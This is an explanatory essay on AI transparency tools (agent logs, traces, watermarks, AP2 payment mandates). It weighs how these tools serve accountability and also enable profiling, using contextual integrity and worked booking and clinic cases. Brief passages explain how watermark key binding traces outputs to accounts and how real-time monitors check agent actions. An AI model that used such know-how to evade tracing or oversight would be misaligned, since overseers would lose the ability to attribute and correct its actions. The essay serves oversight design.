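# Judging AI transparency tools that serve both accountability and surveillance

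## How the same record serves oversight and surveillance

AI transparency tools are records and signals that let people trace what an AI system did and who is responsible for it. They include activity logs, traces of an AI agent's steps, watermarks in generated text and images, and identifiers that agents present to the services they use. (An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks, such as booking a trip, with little human direction.) Regulators, companies and courts want these tools because they cannot question a system's conduct without knowing what it did. The same tools can also let someone track the system's users, so anyone who has to approve, reject or redesign one faces a conflict of values. Two established methods help with this conflict. Contextual integrity is a way to test whether flows of information suit their social setting, and value sensitive design is a way to find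 conflicts among the values of everyone a technology affects.

### One purchase, two uses

The Agentic Payment Protocol (AP2) is a specification for payments that AI agents make on people's behalf. Its basic document is the mandate, a signed authorisation. In an example from AP2's *Payment Mandate*, an open mandate lets a shopping agent spend up to $200 at a shop named Demo Merchant within one hour. A closed mandate follows thirteen seconds later, for a payment of $199.00 to that shop from a card ending in 4242. The record holds the payee, the amount, the card, the time and a transaction number.

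That transaction number is a hash, a short code that anyone can compute from a document and that changes if the document changes. Here the document is the shop's signed checkout, which travels in a separate record, AP2's *Checkout Mandate*. Under the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a shopping standard that works with AP2, the checkout must list the items and may describe the buyer, according to UCP's *AP2 Mandates* (2026).

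If the buyer complains about the $199 charge, whoever handles the dispute under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* brings the payment and checkout halves together, recomputes the hash and compares it with the transaction number. Matching hashes and valid signatures are good evidence of what the buyer authorised and what each party saw. If the buyer had set a limit of $150, the same check would show that the charge exceeded it.

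Each record carries an identifier for the card, so a payment company that keeps these records could sort them by card. An advertiser could then learn a good deal from a payment to a fertility clinic in March and another to a pram shop in November, even without the item lists. It could learn more with the lists, and the hash used to settle the dispute also links them to the payments.

Evidence for liability is a primary objective of AP2, and data minimisation is one of its principles. The shop receives the checkout half of the record, and the payment companies receive the payment half. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* describes the hash as a way to join the two in a dispute. But the shopping agent can hold both halves, and one company may play several of the protocol's roles. The specification also treats retention periods and sharing with other parties as out of scope, and merchants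 have a motive to keep customer data. TechRepublic's *AI Shopping Traffic Raises Retail Customer Data Concerns* (2026) reports that brands want shoppers who arrive through AI to complete their purchases on the brand's own site so that the brand keeps that data.

### Who answers and who is watched

Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Examples include a minister before parliament and a doctor before a disciplinary tribunal. Keeping a record, or even publishing it, is not enough, because no particular forum has to examine it and nobody has to answer. In the purchase dispute, the actor is the deployer, the organisation that runs the agent and offers it to users,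 since the agent itself cannot pay a refund. The forum might be a card network or a court.

It matters who holds whom to account. Bovens traces accountability back to 1085, when William I required England's property holders to render a count of what they possessed, and royal agents listed the results in the Domesday Books. The sovereign held subjects to account, whereas in modern usage citizens question the authorities. A buyer can use a purchase record against a deployer, and a deployer or a government can use the same record to keep track of buyers.

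The second use is surveillance, which the sociologist David Lyon (2022) defines in *Surveillance* as "focused, systematic and routine attention to personal details" for purposes that include protection as well as influence and management. This definition also covers a health agency tracking an epidemic, so a practice is not wrong simply because it counts as surveillance. The worry about transparency tools is the narrower one of sustained, purposeful observation of people in order to influence, manage or control them.

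Surveillance with such tools builds on simpler operations. Attribution assigns an act or output to the account, agent or person behind it, such as a payment to an agent and the buyer it acted for. Linkability is the ability to tell that two records come from the same source, even if no one can name it. *Watermarking Should Be Treated as a Monitoring Primitive* (Aremu, Zhang and Lukas, 2026) expresses this as deciding whether e(x₁) = e(x₂), where e(x) is the entity that generated output x. Two payments with the same card identifier are linkable before anyone learns the cardholder's name, and once someone attributes one to the cardholder, they can attribute the other too. Profiling combines records about one person to infer traits or predict conduct, as with the clinic and the pram shop.

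### The tools

An activity log is a record of some of an agent's inputs and outputs. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, expect deployers, and the services that agents call, to keep these logs, mainly so that investigators can work out after an incident what happened and whose choices led to it. A deployer's logs can range from a summary of significant actions to a record of every message and every change to the agent's memory.

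An interaction trace connects an agent's steps across tools, services and other agents. A flight-booking site has a record of the booking and a bank has a record of the payment, but the trace shows that both were part of the same task. Investigators need that connection when a fault spreads from one agent to another, because each separate log may look normal.

Watermarks are hidden signals in generated content that a detector can recover. A zero-bit watermark shows only that the mark is present, while a multi-bit watermark carries a message, which can be an account number. Even a zero-bit watermark can identify an account if the provider assigns each account its own key, which is called key binding. The key whose detector responds most strongly indicates the account. Aremu and colleagues found that this method identified the correct account for at least 96% of outputs with up to 16 accounts.

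An agent identifier is a label or credential showing that an AI agent is involved. Some designs also show which agent it is and whom it is acting for. An identifier can be as simple as a line in the header of a web request. Chan and colleagues also describe a fuller version, the agent card, which could list the agent's permissions, the goals its user gave it and the people responsible for it.

The table compares the tools, drawing on Chan and colleagues for logs, traces and identifiers, and on Aremu and colleagues for watermarks.

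| Tool | What it links | Where the record sits | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity log | An agent's inputs and outputs to an account | With the deployer, and with each service the agent called | The holder, and anyone the holder gives access |
| Interaction trace | Steps in several places to one task, and so to the user who set it | With whoever combines the separate logs, often the deployer | Whoever combines them; each service alone sees only its own part |
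| Watermark | A text or image to a provider or, with separate keys, to an account | In the content, wherever it goes; the list of keys stays with the provider | Anyone with the detector; naming an account also takes the list of keys. With some designs outsiders can learn an account's pattern from samples |
| Agent identifier | A request or transaction to an agent, and sometimes to its user | On the request, and in the files of whoever receives it | Whichever parties the design makes it visible to, such as a shop, a bank or another agent |

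The main difference between logs and watermarks is that a provider keeps its logs and can stop sharing them, but it cannot remove a watermark from an essay that somebody has already published. Anyone who later obtains the detector and the keys can still read that watermark.

### From oversight to profiling

The argument that these tools cannot serve oversight without also enabling profiling goes like this:

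1. To hold someone to account for an AI system's act, a forum has to attribute the act to someone.
2. The forum does this after the event, so the link between the act and that someone has to last.
3. Anyone who can use a lasting link once can use it again, for another purpose.
4. Repeated use on one person's records produces a profile.

If all of this holds, a tool that makes oversight possible makes profiling possible too.

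The general need for attribution is hard to dispute. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes Olsen's description of accountability as "establishing facts and assigning causality and responsibility", and responsibility has to be assigned to someone. But the responsible party can be an organisation. Bovens describes forums that hold an organisation to account for the collective outcome, so they don't have to identify individuals. Suppose a regulator suspects that a shopping agent steers buyers towards shops that pay its deployer a commission. The regulator needs many purchases tied to the deployer, but not the buyers' names. Names become necessary when a user's own conduct is in question, as when somebody runs a scam through an agent, or when a particular user wants a refund. So a good part of oversight needs no link to a person, and the need for attribution justifies such a link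 only in the rest.

Real-time monitoring, in which software checks an agent's actions as they happen and blocks some of them, can reduce the set of records worth keeping. A forum that judges past conduct still needs some records, and Bovens treats accountability as retrospective by nature. Chan and colleagues stress that real-time monitoring requires no stored logs, and that some cloud companies already offer business customers a service without logging, subject to live checks for abuse. These checks work for clear rules, such as a spending cap, but not for harm that nobody can recognise at the time. Chan and colleagues give the example of an agent that screens and hires job candidates, whose bias might show only when someone compares its decisions across many companies.

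The claim about reuse has the best support. Aremu and colleagues imagine a provider that gives an authority its watermark detector and list of keys for one investigation. Unless someone withdraws the detector and changes the keys when the case closes, the authority can keep tracing what the accounts linked to those keys produce, without new technology or another request. They note that they showed this is possible but have not observed misuse.

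*Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 100 practitioners on how their organisations use records. 47% said their organisations used records to monitor or improve staff performance, 41% reported recording information about users, and only 18% agreed that reuse of the data was a concern. The sample came from an online recruitment platform, and most respondents had five years' experience or less. Some employers will have planned to use the records for staff performance from the start, so the 47% figure does not show that records kept for one purpose were later used for another. The survey does show that one set of records commonly serves several purposes, and that few of the people close to it worry about this. As an example of records being put to a new use, the paper cites press reports that Amazon used sales records from independent sellers on its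 platform to find profitable markets and launch competing products.

### How far the property is the same

Accountability and surveillance are distinct. Defenders of watermarking argue that attribution cannot be a risk of watermarking because it is the purpose. Aremu and colleagues partly agree. They regard authorised attribution for a stated purpose as the intended use, but are concerned about attribution being repeated across contexts.

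To settle the dispute over the $199, an adjudicator needs the checkout that matches one transaction number, while an analyst profiling the buyer needs every checkout that matches one card. A lookup service that accepts only transaction numbers gives the adjudicator what he or she needs and gives the analyst little help. AP2's designers suggest something similar, an automated way to fetch a checkout by its transaction number. A card network could still use such a service to build a profile, because it already holds the transaction numbers for all of a cardholder's payments and could submit them one after another. But if the buyer made 40 purchases in a year, the profile would take 40 requests instead of the one needed for the dispute, and an operator can require a reason for each request and notice the extra ones.

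So the link remains, but a designer can limit its scope, how often people use it and who can use it. Chan and colleagues propose giving anyone who seeks access only the detail and records that a legitimate objective requires, and identifiable data only if they show a compelling need or a third party approves. For watermarks, Aremu and colleagues would limit how finely keys divide users, how long each key lasts and who may query the detector. They have not tested these limits, and they concede that restricting access does not control what people who still have it do.

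Other privacy harms can be fixed without weakening oversight, and an assessor should insist on those fixes. If a deployer stores its purchase log unencrypted, a thief who gets into the server can read it. Encrypting the log prevents this, and an investigator with the key can still answer all the same questions. AP2 includes similar fixes. It requires random data in the hashes so that outsiders cannot guess the contents. It also requires agents to hide conditions that a given shop does not need to see. If the buyer approved five shops, for example, the chosen one does not learn about the other four.

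We can tell them apart by asking whether the investigator could still answer the same questions after the change. Some measures that look like good data practice fail that test. Chappidi and colleagues recall a British police face recognition system that protected privacy by deleting the images of people it did not recognise, which hindered attempts to find out whether the system was fair. In such cases the conflict between privacy and oversight is real, and someone has to decide how much oversight to give up.

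### When the agent's record becomes the user's

Chan and colleagues explain that if agents take over a wide variety of people's activities, information about the agents "might be tantamount to information about the users". When a person delegates a single purchase, the log covers only that purchase, but if they also delegate travel, correspondence and medical appointments, it becomes something like their diary, even though every line describes the agent's conduct.

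Records of what an AI agent does for someone may be easier to read than records of what people do themselves. When people act for themselves, the shop has a record of the purchase, the bank of the payment and the clinic of the appointment, so an observer has to gather the pieces. An agent's activity passes through its deployer, which can see the instructions as well as the results. Chan and colleagues warn that governments or deployers could abuse that central position for unjustified surveillance.

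How much a log reveals about customers depends on how much they delegate to the agent, which can change even if the tool doesn't. The same fields that reveal little when customers use an agent for occasional purchases will reveal a great deal once they use it every day. An approval based on occasional use needs to be reviewed once use becomes daily.

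## Stating what the overseer needs to know

Assessing a transparency tool starts with stating its purpose precisely enough that a reader can tell which records are needed. "Supporting investigations" is too vague, because almost any record could support some investigation. A usable purpose statement names the actor who must answer, the forum that will judge, the question the forum must settle, the consequence that may follow, and the least information needed to settle the question.

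The actor and the forum come from Bovens's definition of accountability. Naming the consequence helps assessors check the other items. A regulator who might suspend a product needs firmer evidence than a company deciding whether to send a customer a voucher. If nobody can name a consequence, the tool collects information about people without holding anyone accountable. The information comes last because it should follow from the question, and assessors who start with the data a tool already produces can usually think of a question to fit it.

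### Two purposes for one booking agent

Suppose a company runs an agent that books 400,000 flights a year. A regulator wants to know how often it gets bookings wrong. One traveller asked for a flight on 14 May and got a non-refundable £320 ticket for 14 June. Both cases concern wrong bookings, but they lead to different purpose statements.

| | How often bookings go wrong | One traveller's refund |
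|---|---|---|
| Actor | The deployer | The deployer |
| Forum | A consumer regulator | An ombudsman |
| Question | In what share of bookings did the ticket differ from the user's instruction? | Did the agent buy a ticket outside this traveller's instruction, and what did it cost? |
| Possible consequence | An order to correct or suspend the agent | A refund of £320 |
| Least information | Totals of right and wrong bookings, by kind of error | The instruction, the purchase, the confirmation the traveller saw, and where to send the money |

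The regulator doesn't need identities or every booking. If an auditor checks a random sample of 1,000 of the 400,000 bookings and finds 20 wrong, the estimated error rate is 2%, and the true rate very probably lies between about 1% and 3%. That may be enough to decide whether to order a correction without reading the rest.

Somebody still has to compare 1,000 instructions with 1,000 tickets. Removing the names doesn't always hide who the passengers are, since a rare route on a particular date can identify someone. The auditor could do the comparison on the deployer's premises, record only whether the date, route, passengers and price matched, and send the regulator only totals. The auditor should also draw the sample, because a deployer that chose it could leave out its worst bookings.

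The refund does require an identity, because the money has to reach the right person. But the traveller can supply a booking reference, so the ombudsman can ask for that one record and has no reason to see the traveller's other trips. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) recommends that every challenge to an agent's action start from an identifier like this. It would also let people who never used the agent bring challenges in the same way, such as a companion whose ticket the agent booked for the wrong day.

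Writing a separate statement for each purpose is safer, because a single statement about "investigating wrong bookings" would cover both, and the regulator could then cite the refund as a reason for asking for names.

### Choosing the records

Chappidi and colleagues distinguish between records that come from a system and records about it. Records from the system describe what it did in use, such as the bookings an agent made. Records about the system cover how an organisation commissioned, built, tested and deployed it. This second kind often contains little about users, apart from training data, so it is worth asking early whether it can answer the overseer's question.

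*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a bank whose chatbot steers a customer towards a mortgage that the bank's underwriters later find unsuitable. The investigators need to know which version of the model was running, what instructions and settings it had, who approved its release and whether anyone applied an emergency fix. They also need that customer's conversation with the chatbot, but they don't need to read any other customer's. In many organisations, the information about the model and its release is scattered across configuration files, tracking tools and email threads. The paper proposes that organisations log approvals and waivers as separate entries alongside the technical data.

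When a question does need records from the system, the assessor has to decide how detailed they should be. A summary such as "booked a flight to Lisbon" is enough to count bookings but not to explain a wrong one. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting security incidents that involve agents, lists several ways an agent's use of a tool can go wrong. The tool may malfunction, or the agent may choose the wrong tool, give it the wrong input or use several tools in the wrong order. If a traveller wanted to fly on 14 May but got a ticket for June, the deployer is probably at fault if the agent sent "14 June" to the airline's booking system. If the agent sent "14 May", the airline may owe the refund. Only a record of the exact request can distinguish these cases, and it need not include the rest of the traveller's conversation with the agent.

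Access is a separate decision from recording. Chan and colleagues describe two ways to vary it:

- **How much each record reveals.** The forum may receive aggregated information, meaning totals and averages; de-identified records, which describe single events without naming anyone; or identifiable records.
- **How many records the forum can reach.** It may have all of them, those that match an approved query, or particular records that it requests with a compelling reason.

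These settings can combine in any way. The regulator in the example receives aggregated information about a sample of all bookings, while the ombudsman receives one identifiable record on request. Even totals can identify someone if the group is small enough, as when a monthly table shows a single wrong booking from a village airport. Chan and colleagues mention one protection, differential privacy, which adds random noise so that no one person's record noticeably changes the published figures.

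Some questions justify collecting identifiable records on a large scale. According to Chan and colleagues, the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission collects personal information about traders above a certain volume so that it can add up each trader's positions across accounts and brokers. Totals from each broker would not be enough, because they would not show which accounts belong to the same trader. Whether a question justifies such records depends on whether it concerns a person's combined conduct, so measuring a booking agent's error rate would not justify them.

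### Detailed records that leave out authority

A very detailed record can still lack the information the forum needs to answer its question. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public documents about AI agents (46 research papers and 17 other sources, such as technical documentation and governance frameworks). One coder judged whether each document described a series of functions clearly, partially, unclearly or not at all.

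The documents described what agents do much better than how anyone could question it. Forty were clear about the tools an agent used and 37 about traces or other monitoring. Only 17 were clear about the limits of the agent's authority, 6 about where someone could stop the agent before a consequential step, 2 about how to reverse or repair the effects, and 1 about how an affected person could challenge an action.

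The traces mostly serve developers, who use them to reproduce faults and score an agent's performance. Shi and DiFranzo give the example of a tool history that shows an agent sent a message, but not which user request authorised the recipient or which policy allowed it. In the booking case, a trace might record every page the agent opened without showing whether the traveller had agreed to a non-refundable fare.

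More detail of the same kind would not fix this. A short entry, much like the signed mandates in AP2, would help by stating who authorised the purchase, within what limits and until when. *Beyond Predictable Paths* also recommends tracking authentication tokens, the credentials that give an agent access to a tool, so that investigators can attribute its actions. This is useful, but a credential shows only what the agent was able to do. For example, access to a customer's airline account does not by itself authorise the agent to cancel the customer's other flights.

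Shi and DiFranzo chose documents that described agents in detail, relied on a single coder and assessed only what was visible in the documents, so their results don't show how many deployed systems lack these controls. Many of the papers were about agents' capabilities and had no particular reason to describe a complaints process. If descriptions coded as "partial" count, traces appear in 60 of the documents, stopping points in 46 and ways to challenge an action in 29, which is a smaller gap but still a gap. The study is a good reason to check any proposed trace for evidence of authority, but it is weak evidence of how often that evidence is missing in practice.

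Shi and DiFranzo suggest deriving several views from one underlying record, all tied to the same action identifier. Developers would see the full sequence of steps and errors, and auditors would see permissions and the versions of policies in force. An affected person would see only the action that concerned them, the authority claimed for it, the organisation responsible and how to seek a correction. OpenAI has proposed a related ledger of an agent's actions, which users can check afterwards without having to approve every step. An assessor can match each view to a purpose statement, and a view that matches none probably shouldn't exist.

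### How record-keeping changes the work

Even a well-chosen record can change the conduct it describes. In the 1990s, the computer scientist Philip Agre developed a theory of how this happens. His *Surveillance and capture* contrasts the familiar picture of surveillance, drawn from experience of secret police, with capture, in which organisations rearrange people's activities so that computers can track them. *Changing Places* (Agre, 2001) presents capture as a reconstruction of the traditional methods of systems analysis, the work of designing software for organisations. On that account, capture can happen without anyone intending to spy.

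Capture has five phases, which Chappidi and colleagues set out in their paper on record-keeping. Suppose the travel company has employees check the agent's bookings before it pays for them:

1. **Analysis.** The company breaks the checking into basic units, such as opening a booking, comparing the dates and approving the fare.
2. **Articulation.** It decides how the units may fit together, which Agre calls a grammar of action. Here an employee must open the booking, compare the dates and select a reason before approving it.
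3. **Imposition.** The company gets employees to work this way, through managers' instructions and through software that blocks approval until they select a reason.
4. **Instrumentation.** The software records the time of each step, and employees begin to adapt their work to the recording.
5. **Elaboration.** The company stores and analyses the records and merges them with others. It might now calculate how many bookings each employee checks in an hour.

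The company may have started by asking whether employees really check the agent's bookings. It ends up measuring how fast each employee works, which gives employees a reason to click through faster and makes the records weaker evidence that they checked.

Chappidi and colleagues use the term "accountability capture" for the changes organisations make when they keep records for accountability, and the effects that follow. To look for it in practice, they screened 400 people with software development experience through the recruitment platform Prolific and surveyed 100 who said they worked with or managed algorithmic systems.

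Of these, 87% said their organisation recorded information about its system automatically. The most common reason was to monitor or improve the system's performance, which 74% selected, while 31% selected legal and regulatory compliance. This fits the finding about traces, since records a company keeps to improve a product may not contain what an outside forum needs.

In the same survey, 22% of respondents said employees had changed their behaviour after record-keeping began, and 23% said employees had tried to evade or resist it. Some changes were welcome, such as taking more care over customers' details. But one respondent described people making mass changes to data to meet their performance targets and reversing them after the audit, which would have misled an auditor who relied on that data.

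Respondents described their own workplaces, and the researchers did not check the answers against the organisations' records. People who evade record-keeping usually hide it, so the 23% could be too low. The sample was not random, and even a random sample of 100 would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way on these figures. The survey is therefore better evidence that these effects occur than of how common they are. The questions covered algorithmic systems in general, including software for hiring and purchasing, so the survey is not direct evidence about AI agents.

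Still, it gives an assessor two things to add to the purpose statement: who makes the entries and what those people stand to gain or lose from them. Technical protection against tampering can reveal that someone altered an entry later, but not that an employee approved a booking without looking at it.

### When nobody knows what an investigation will need

A serious objection to this approach is that investigators often learn what they need only after something has gone wrong. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists three kinds of useful information: activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about its tools. Investigators may also have to re-create an incident to find out why a model behaved as it did. Someone writing a purpose statement a year earlier would be unlikely to anticipate all of these needs.

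For this reason, published guidance for agent developers tends to favour broad logging. It commonly recommends recording inputs, tool requests, outputs and the agent's reasoning, including plans it considered and rejected. Google's guidance recommends much of this, but warns that the logs become targets for attackers because they can contain what users typed. Chappidi and colleagues describe organisations that may "cast the net wide" and narrow their records once they understand the system better. This approach conflicts with common data protection principles, under which organisations should record only what they need for a specific purpose and keep it only as long as necessary.

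The objection that a narrow record will leave some questions unanswered is correct, but keeping everything is a weaker remedy than it looks. A vast archive can still lack evidence of who authorised an action, and it remains available for any other use someone later thinks of.

A deployer can instead record everything, overwrite the records after a short, fixed period, and preserve only those relevant to a dispute. If a traveller complains or a bank reverses a payment, the system copies the relevant records into a separate store and does not delete them until the dispute ends. Shi and DiFranzo recommend this kind of selective preservation once a dispute begins, along with retention periods that depend on the type of action. The deployer can keep the preserved records itself, since Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan allow for companies to retain sensitive information, such as users' prompts, and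 release it to investigators on request.

Logs kept only briefly may be gone before anyone notices a problem. Chan and colleagues found in 2024 that Google's "no-logging" service for business customers still kept logs for 72 hours. That would help a traveller who spots the wrong date in the confirmation email, but not one who discovers it at the airport three weeks later. For bookings, the deployer should therefore keep a small record of each purchase for as long as a traveller can reasonably claim, containing the instruction, the authorisation, the request to the airline and the confirmation. The deployer can delete the pages the agent browsed and its intermediate reasoning after a few days unless someone triggers a hold.

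The affected person and the forum should both be able to trigger a hold on deletion, because if only the deployer decides what counts as an incident, it can let inconvenient evidence expire. A complaint should be enough to trigger the hold, before anyone has decided whether the complaint has merit.

A regulator can't use holds to measure how often bookings go wrong, because holds preserve only the cases somebody noticed. The regulator needs a random sample that includes bookings nobody complained about, and the deployer has to start collecting it before the regulator asks. Slow harms, such as bias in a hiring agent, also require a sample because individual rejections may not trigger a hold. Detecting bias against older applicants takes a sample collected over a long period that includes applicants' age groups, which the deployer could not add afterwards.

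## Testing information flows with contextual integrity

A precise purpose can still be a bad reason to see someone's records. For example, an insurer that wants to charge higher premiums to people with heart trouble can say exactly which appointments it needs to know about. An assessor can use contextual integrity to judge whether the insurer should receive that information at all.

Helen Nissenbaum, an information scientist at Cornell Tech, set out the theory in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) to explain what was wrong with surveillance in public. Older theories had trouble objecting to street cameras and shopper cards because the people they recorded were already in plain view. She built on the political philosopher Michael Walzer's idea that society has separate spheres, each with its own standards of justice. She argued that personal information should flow according to the norms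 of its social setting, and that a flow that breaks those norms needs justification.

### Contexts, norms and the five parameters

A context is a social domain, such as health care, education or politics, with its own roles, activities and purposes. In health care, the roles include doctor and patient, the activities include examining and prescribing, and the purposes include curing illness and relieving pain. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, defines a context by its purposes and admits that her earlier work underemphasized them. People disagree about these purposes, for example over whether preventing disease matters more than curing it, and this complicates later steps of the procedure.

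In 2012 the White House proposed that companies should handle personal data in ways that fit the context in which consumers had provided it. Nissenbaum recounts in *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy* (2015) that some firms took "context" to mean their own platform or business model. On that reading, whatever a company's product does with data becomes the standard, so the company can hardly violate it. She argues that the context has to be the social domain, since a doctor owes a patient confidentiality over the phone as much as in the consulting room. An agent that books both restaurants and clinics is one product working in two contexts, so its deployer can't assume that the rules for restaurant bookings also suit medical ones.

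Each context has informational norms, which are shared expectations about who may pass what to whom. Some are laws and others are customs. Colleagues don't usually ask about each other's salaries, but the tax authority can demand to know them. To describe a flow fully enough to compare it with a norm, an assessor has to specify five parameters:

- the subject, whom the information is about;
- the sender;
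- the recipient;
- the information type, such as a diagnosis or a home address;
- the transmission principle, the condition under which the information may pass.

Nissenbaum likens the transmission principle to a sluicegate. When someone applies for a mortgage, a credit bureau sends their credit report to the bank because they have signed a waiver. If the bureau sent the bank the same report without a waiver, the applicant would have good reason to complain.

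Specifying all five parameters can reveal a change that people would otherwise overlook. A street camera, for example, makes the transmission principle no longer reciprocal, because people can't see who is watching them through it as they can when a passer-by looks at them. Defenders of the camera may say that nothing has changed, since any passer-by could already see the people it films.

### Secrecy, control and minimisation

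Nissenbaum argues that people can share personal information without losing privacy, provided the flow is appropriate. Tenants tell landlords about their finances, for example, and taxpayers report their earnings. Under contextual integrity, an ombudsman may likewise read the right record on the right terms without reducing anyone's privacy. If privacy meant secrecy, a view Nissenbaum rejects, every flow of personal information would reduce it, including each log entry an ombudsman reads, and an assessor could ask only whether the loss was justified.

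Nissenbaum treats consent as only one of many transmission principles. This differs from another common view, that privacy means control over one's own information, usually through consent. Information can also be shared in confidence, sold, or disclosed because a law requires it or a judge has authorised it. Consent isn't necessary when health officials need reports of an infectious disease, for example, and it isn't enough when someone clicks "agree" without understanding the terms, since that person hasn't made much of a choice.

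Data minimisation, the practice of collecting no more than a purpose requires, is closer to writing a purpose statement, but the amount of data collected doesn't determine whether a flow is appropriate. An insurer learning only the word "cardiology" is more troubling than a cardiologist reading a patient's whole medical history. Minimisation also depends on who chooses the purpose. Nissenbaum, following the legal scholar Fred Cate, points out that a company free to specify any purpose can justify collecting almost anything. A purpose statement therefore needs a separate check on whether the purpose is legitimate.

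### Describing the clinic booking

Nissenbaum turned the theory into a nine-step procedure. The first five steps describe a practice and the last four evaluate it. *A Roadmap for Applying the Contextual Integrity Framework in Qualitative Privacy Research* (Kumar, Zimmer and Vitak, 2024) supplies questions for each step.

In a hypothetical case, a patient asks an agent to book a cardiology appointment for Tuesday and mentions chest pains that began in March. The agent books Thursday by mistake. The patient turns up on Tuesday, and the clinic later charges them £60 for missing the Thursday appointment. The deployer has kept the patient's instruction, the agent's request to the clinic, the confirmation and a list of the pages the agent opened.

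1. **Describe the practice as information flows.** The assessor works out who is doing what, with which tools, and what is new about it. A patient who phones a clinic tells a receptionist. Here the patient tells a deployer, whose agent tells the clinic, and the deployer keeps a copy. The step produces a list of flows, including any that could start from that copy.
2. **Identify the information types, activities and purposes, and link them to a context.** The record contains symptoms, a medical specialty and a date, and the patient is trying to see a doctor. That places it in health care, although the deployer may think of it as customer service.
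3. **Identify the subjects, senders and recipients.** The assessor names them by role, because "doctor" carries duties that "person A" doesn't. The account holder is not always the subject. Kumar and colleagues mention fitness-tracker users who pointed out that someone could put the device on a dog, and a parent might well use an agent to book for a child.
4. **Identify the transmission principles.** Kumar and colleagues suggest looking for statements of the form "this information flow is fine if…". In interviews with 54 fitness-tracker users, they found conditions such as the doctor needing the data, the user choosing to share it, and nobody else receiving it.
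5. **Find the existing norms and the points where the practice departs from them.** Laws, professional codes, surveys and ordinary practice are all evidence of norms. The result is a comparison between how such information usually travels and how it would travel now.

The table describes four flows that could start from the deployer's record. In the last one, police want to check whether the patient was at the clinic when a burglary took place.

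| | To the user in a dispute | To the deployer's safety staff | To an insurer | To the police |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | The patient | The patient | The patient | The patient |
| Sender | The deployer | The deployer's booking service | The deployer | The deployer |
| Recipient | The patient, as a customer with a complaint | Employees who look for faults in the agent | The company that sets the patient's premiums | Officers investigating the burglary |
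| Information type | The instruction, the request to the clinic and the confirmation | The full record, including symptoms | The clinic, the dates and the reason for the visit | The date and time of one appointment |
| Transmission principle | At the patient's request | Whenever staff think it would be useful | For payment, without the patient's knowledge | With a warrant for that record |
| First assessment | Conforms | No settled norm | Breaches a norm | Conforms |

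The bottom row shows the result of step six, in which the assessor compares each flow with the norms. *Privacy in Context*, Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider's online glossary of the theory, lists three possible results: the flow conforms to a norm, it breaches one, or there is a gap because no norm covers it.

The information flow in the dispute conforms to the norms of its context because customers expect to see records of their own transactions, and patients expect to see information about their own care. If a parent had booked for an adult son, however, the information would be about the son rather than the account holder, and the deployer would need the son's agreement before sending his symptoms to the parent.

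The police flow conforms because a judge has authorised it after finding sufficient grounds. This depends on the warrant being narrow. A demand for everyone who booked at the clinic that week would change the subjects, and a demand for the patient's whole history with the agent would change the information type. Neither demand would be acceptable just because a warrant for one appointment is.

This flow breaks the norm of medical confidentiality. Insurers normally receive some medical information to process claims, but here the patient hasn't made a claim, the deployer sends the information instead of the patient or clinic, and the condition for sending it is payment rather than the patient's agreement.

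No clear rule covers the safety staff. Clinics let administrative employees see what they need to arrange appointments, and companies check the quality of their services. But we can't infer from either practice whether an engineer with no part in a patient's care may read about that patient's chest pains to improve software.

The five parameters have two gaps that affect this kind of assessment. The first is that they can miss reuse. If safety staff receive the record to investigate a fault and later use it to choose advertisements, all five parameters can stay the same. Nissenbaum reports that the computer scientist Anupam Datta urged her to add a parameter for use, and that she is increasingly persuaded, partly because a company can acquire data by buying the firm that holds it. Kumar and colleagues instead consider purpose in the second step. Function creep is a central worry with transparency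 tools, so an assessor should write the permitted use into the transmission principle, for example "to investigate this fault and for nothing else".

The second gap is a disagreement about how to classify anonymity. Kumar and colleagues list it as a transmission principle, while *CI Washing Bingo*, a guide to misuses of the theory, treats it as a description of the information. The guide's classification is more useful here because removing the patient's name changes what the safety staff receive but doesn't determine when they may receive it or what they may do with it.

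### Evaluating the insurer and the safety staff

A breach alone is not a reason to reject a tool. Nissenbaum doesn't want a theory that opposes every new practice, since many new flows are improvements. In step seven, the assessor considers who gains and who loses, and how the flow affects values such as fairness, autonomy and the balance of power. In step eight, the assessor asks what those effects mean for the context's purposes. In step nine, the assessor recommends accepting, rejecting or changing the practice.

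The insurer would be better able to predict which customers are likely to claim. Healthy customers might pay a little less. The patient with chest pains might pay more, perhaps after tests had found nothing wrong, and would have no chance to explain because nobody had told them about the sale. Kumar and colleagues raise the same concern about fitness trackers, which can be inaccurate. One user's tracker recorded dozens of flights of stairs during a hurricane because the air pressure had changed. Another interviewee expected to benefit if insurers saw such data but opposed letting them see it because other people would be penalised.

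Step eight strengthens the case against the sale. Nissenbaum argues that patients who fear where their information will go may lie to doctors or avoid them, which endangers their own health and sometimes other people's. A patient who learned of the sale might leave the chest pains out of the next request or put off booking. This is a prediction, since nobody has measured the effect for booking agents, but the sale does so little for health care that even a small effect would count heavily against it. The recommendation is to prohibit the sale and let patients choose to send their insurer a booking confirmation to support a claim.

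The deployer might offer to sell only dates and clinic addresses as a compromise. An insurer could still infer heart trouble from three visits to a cardiology clinic. Nissenbaum describes such inferences as moving up a "data food chain", in which analysts use lower-order data to produce higher-order data. She argues that the higher-order data needs its own evaluation, even when a company has a right to hold the data it came from. Sometimes that evaluation should lead to tighter limits on the raw data. The United States restricted the flow of Social Security numbers once it became clear how much fraud they made possible, and appointment dates may deserve similar caution.

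Access for the safety staff is harder to judge because it serves patients as well as the company. If the agent confuses Tuesday with Thursday for one patient, it may do so for hundreds, and some of them will wait longer for care they need. But employees would read intimate details about people who never expected it. Unlimited access could also damage the service it is meant to protect, because patients who assume that staff read everything might leave out symptoms the agent needs to choose the right clinic.

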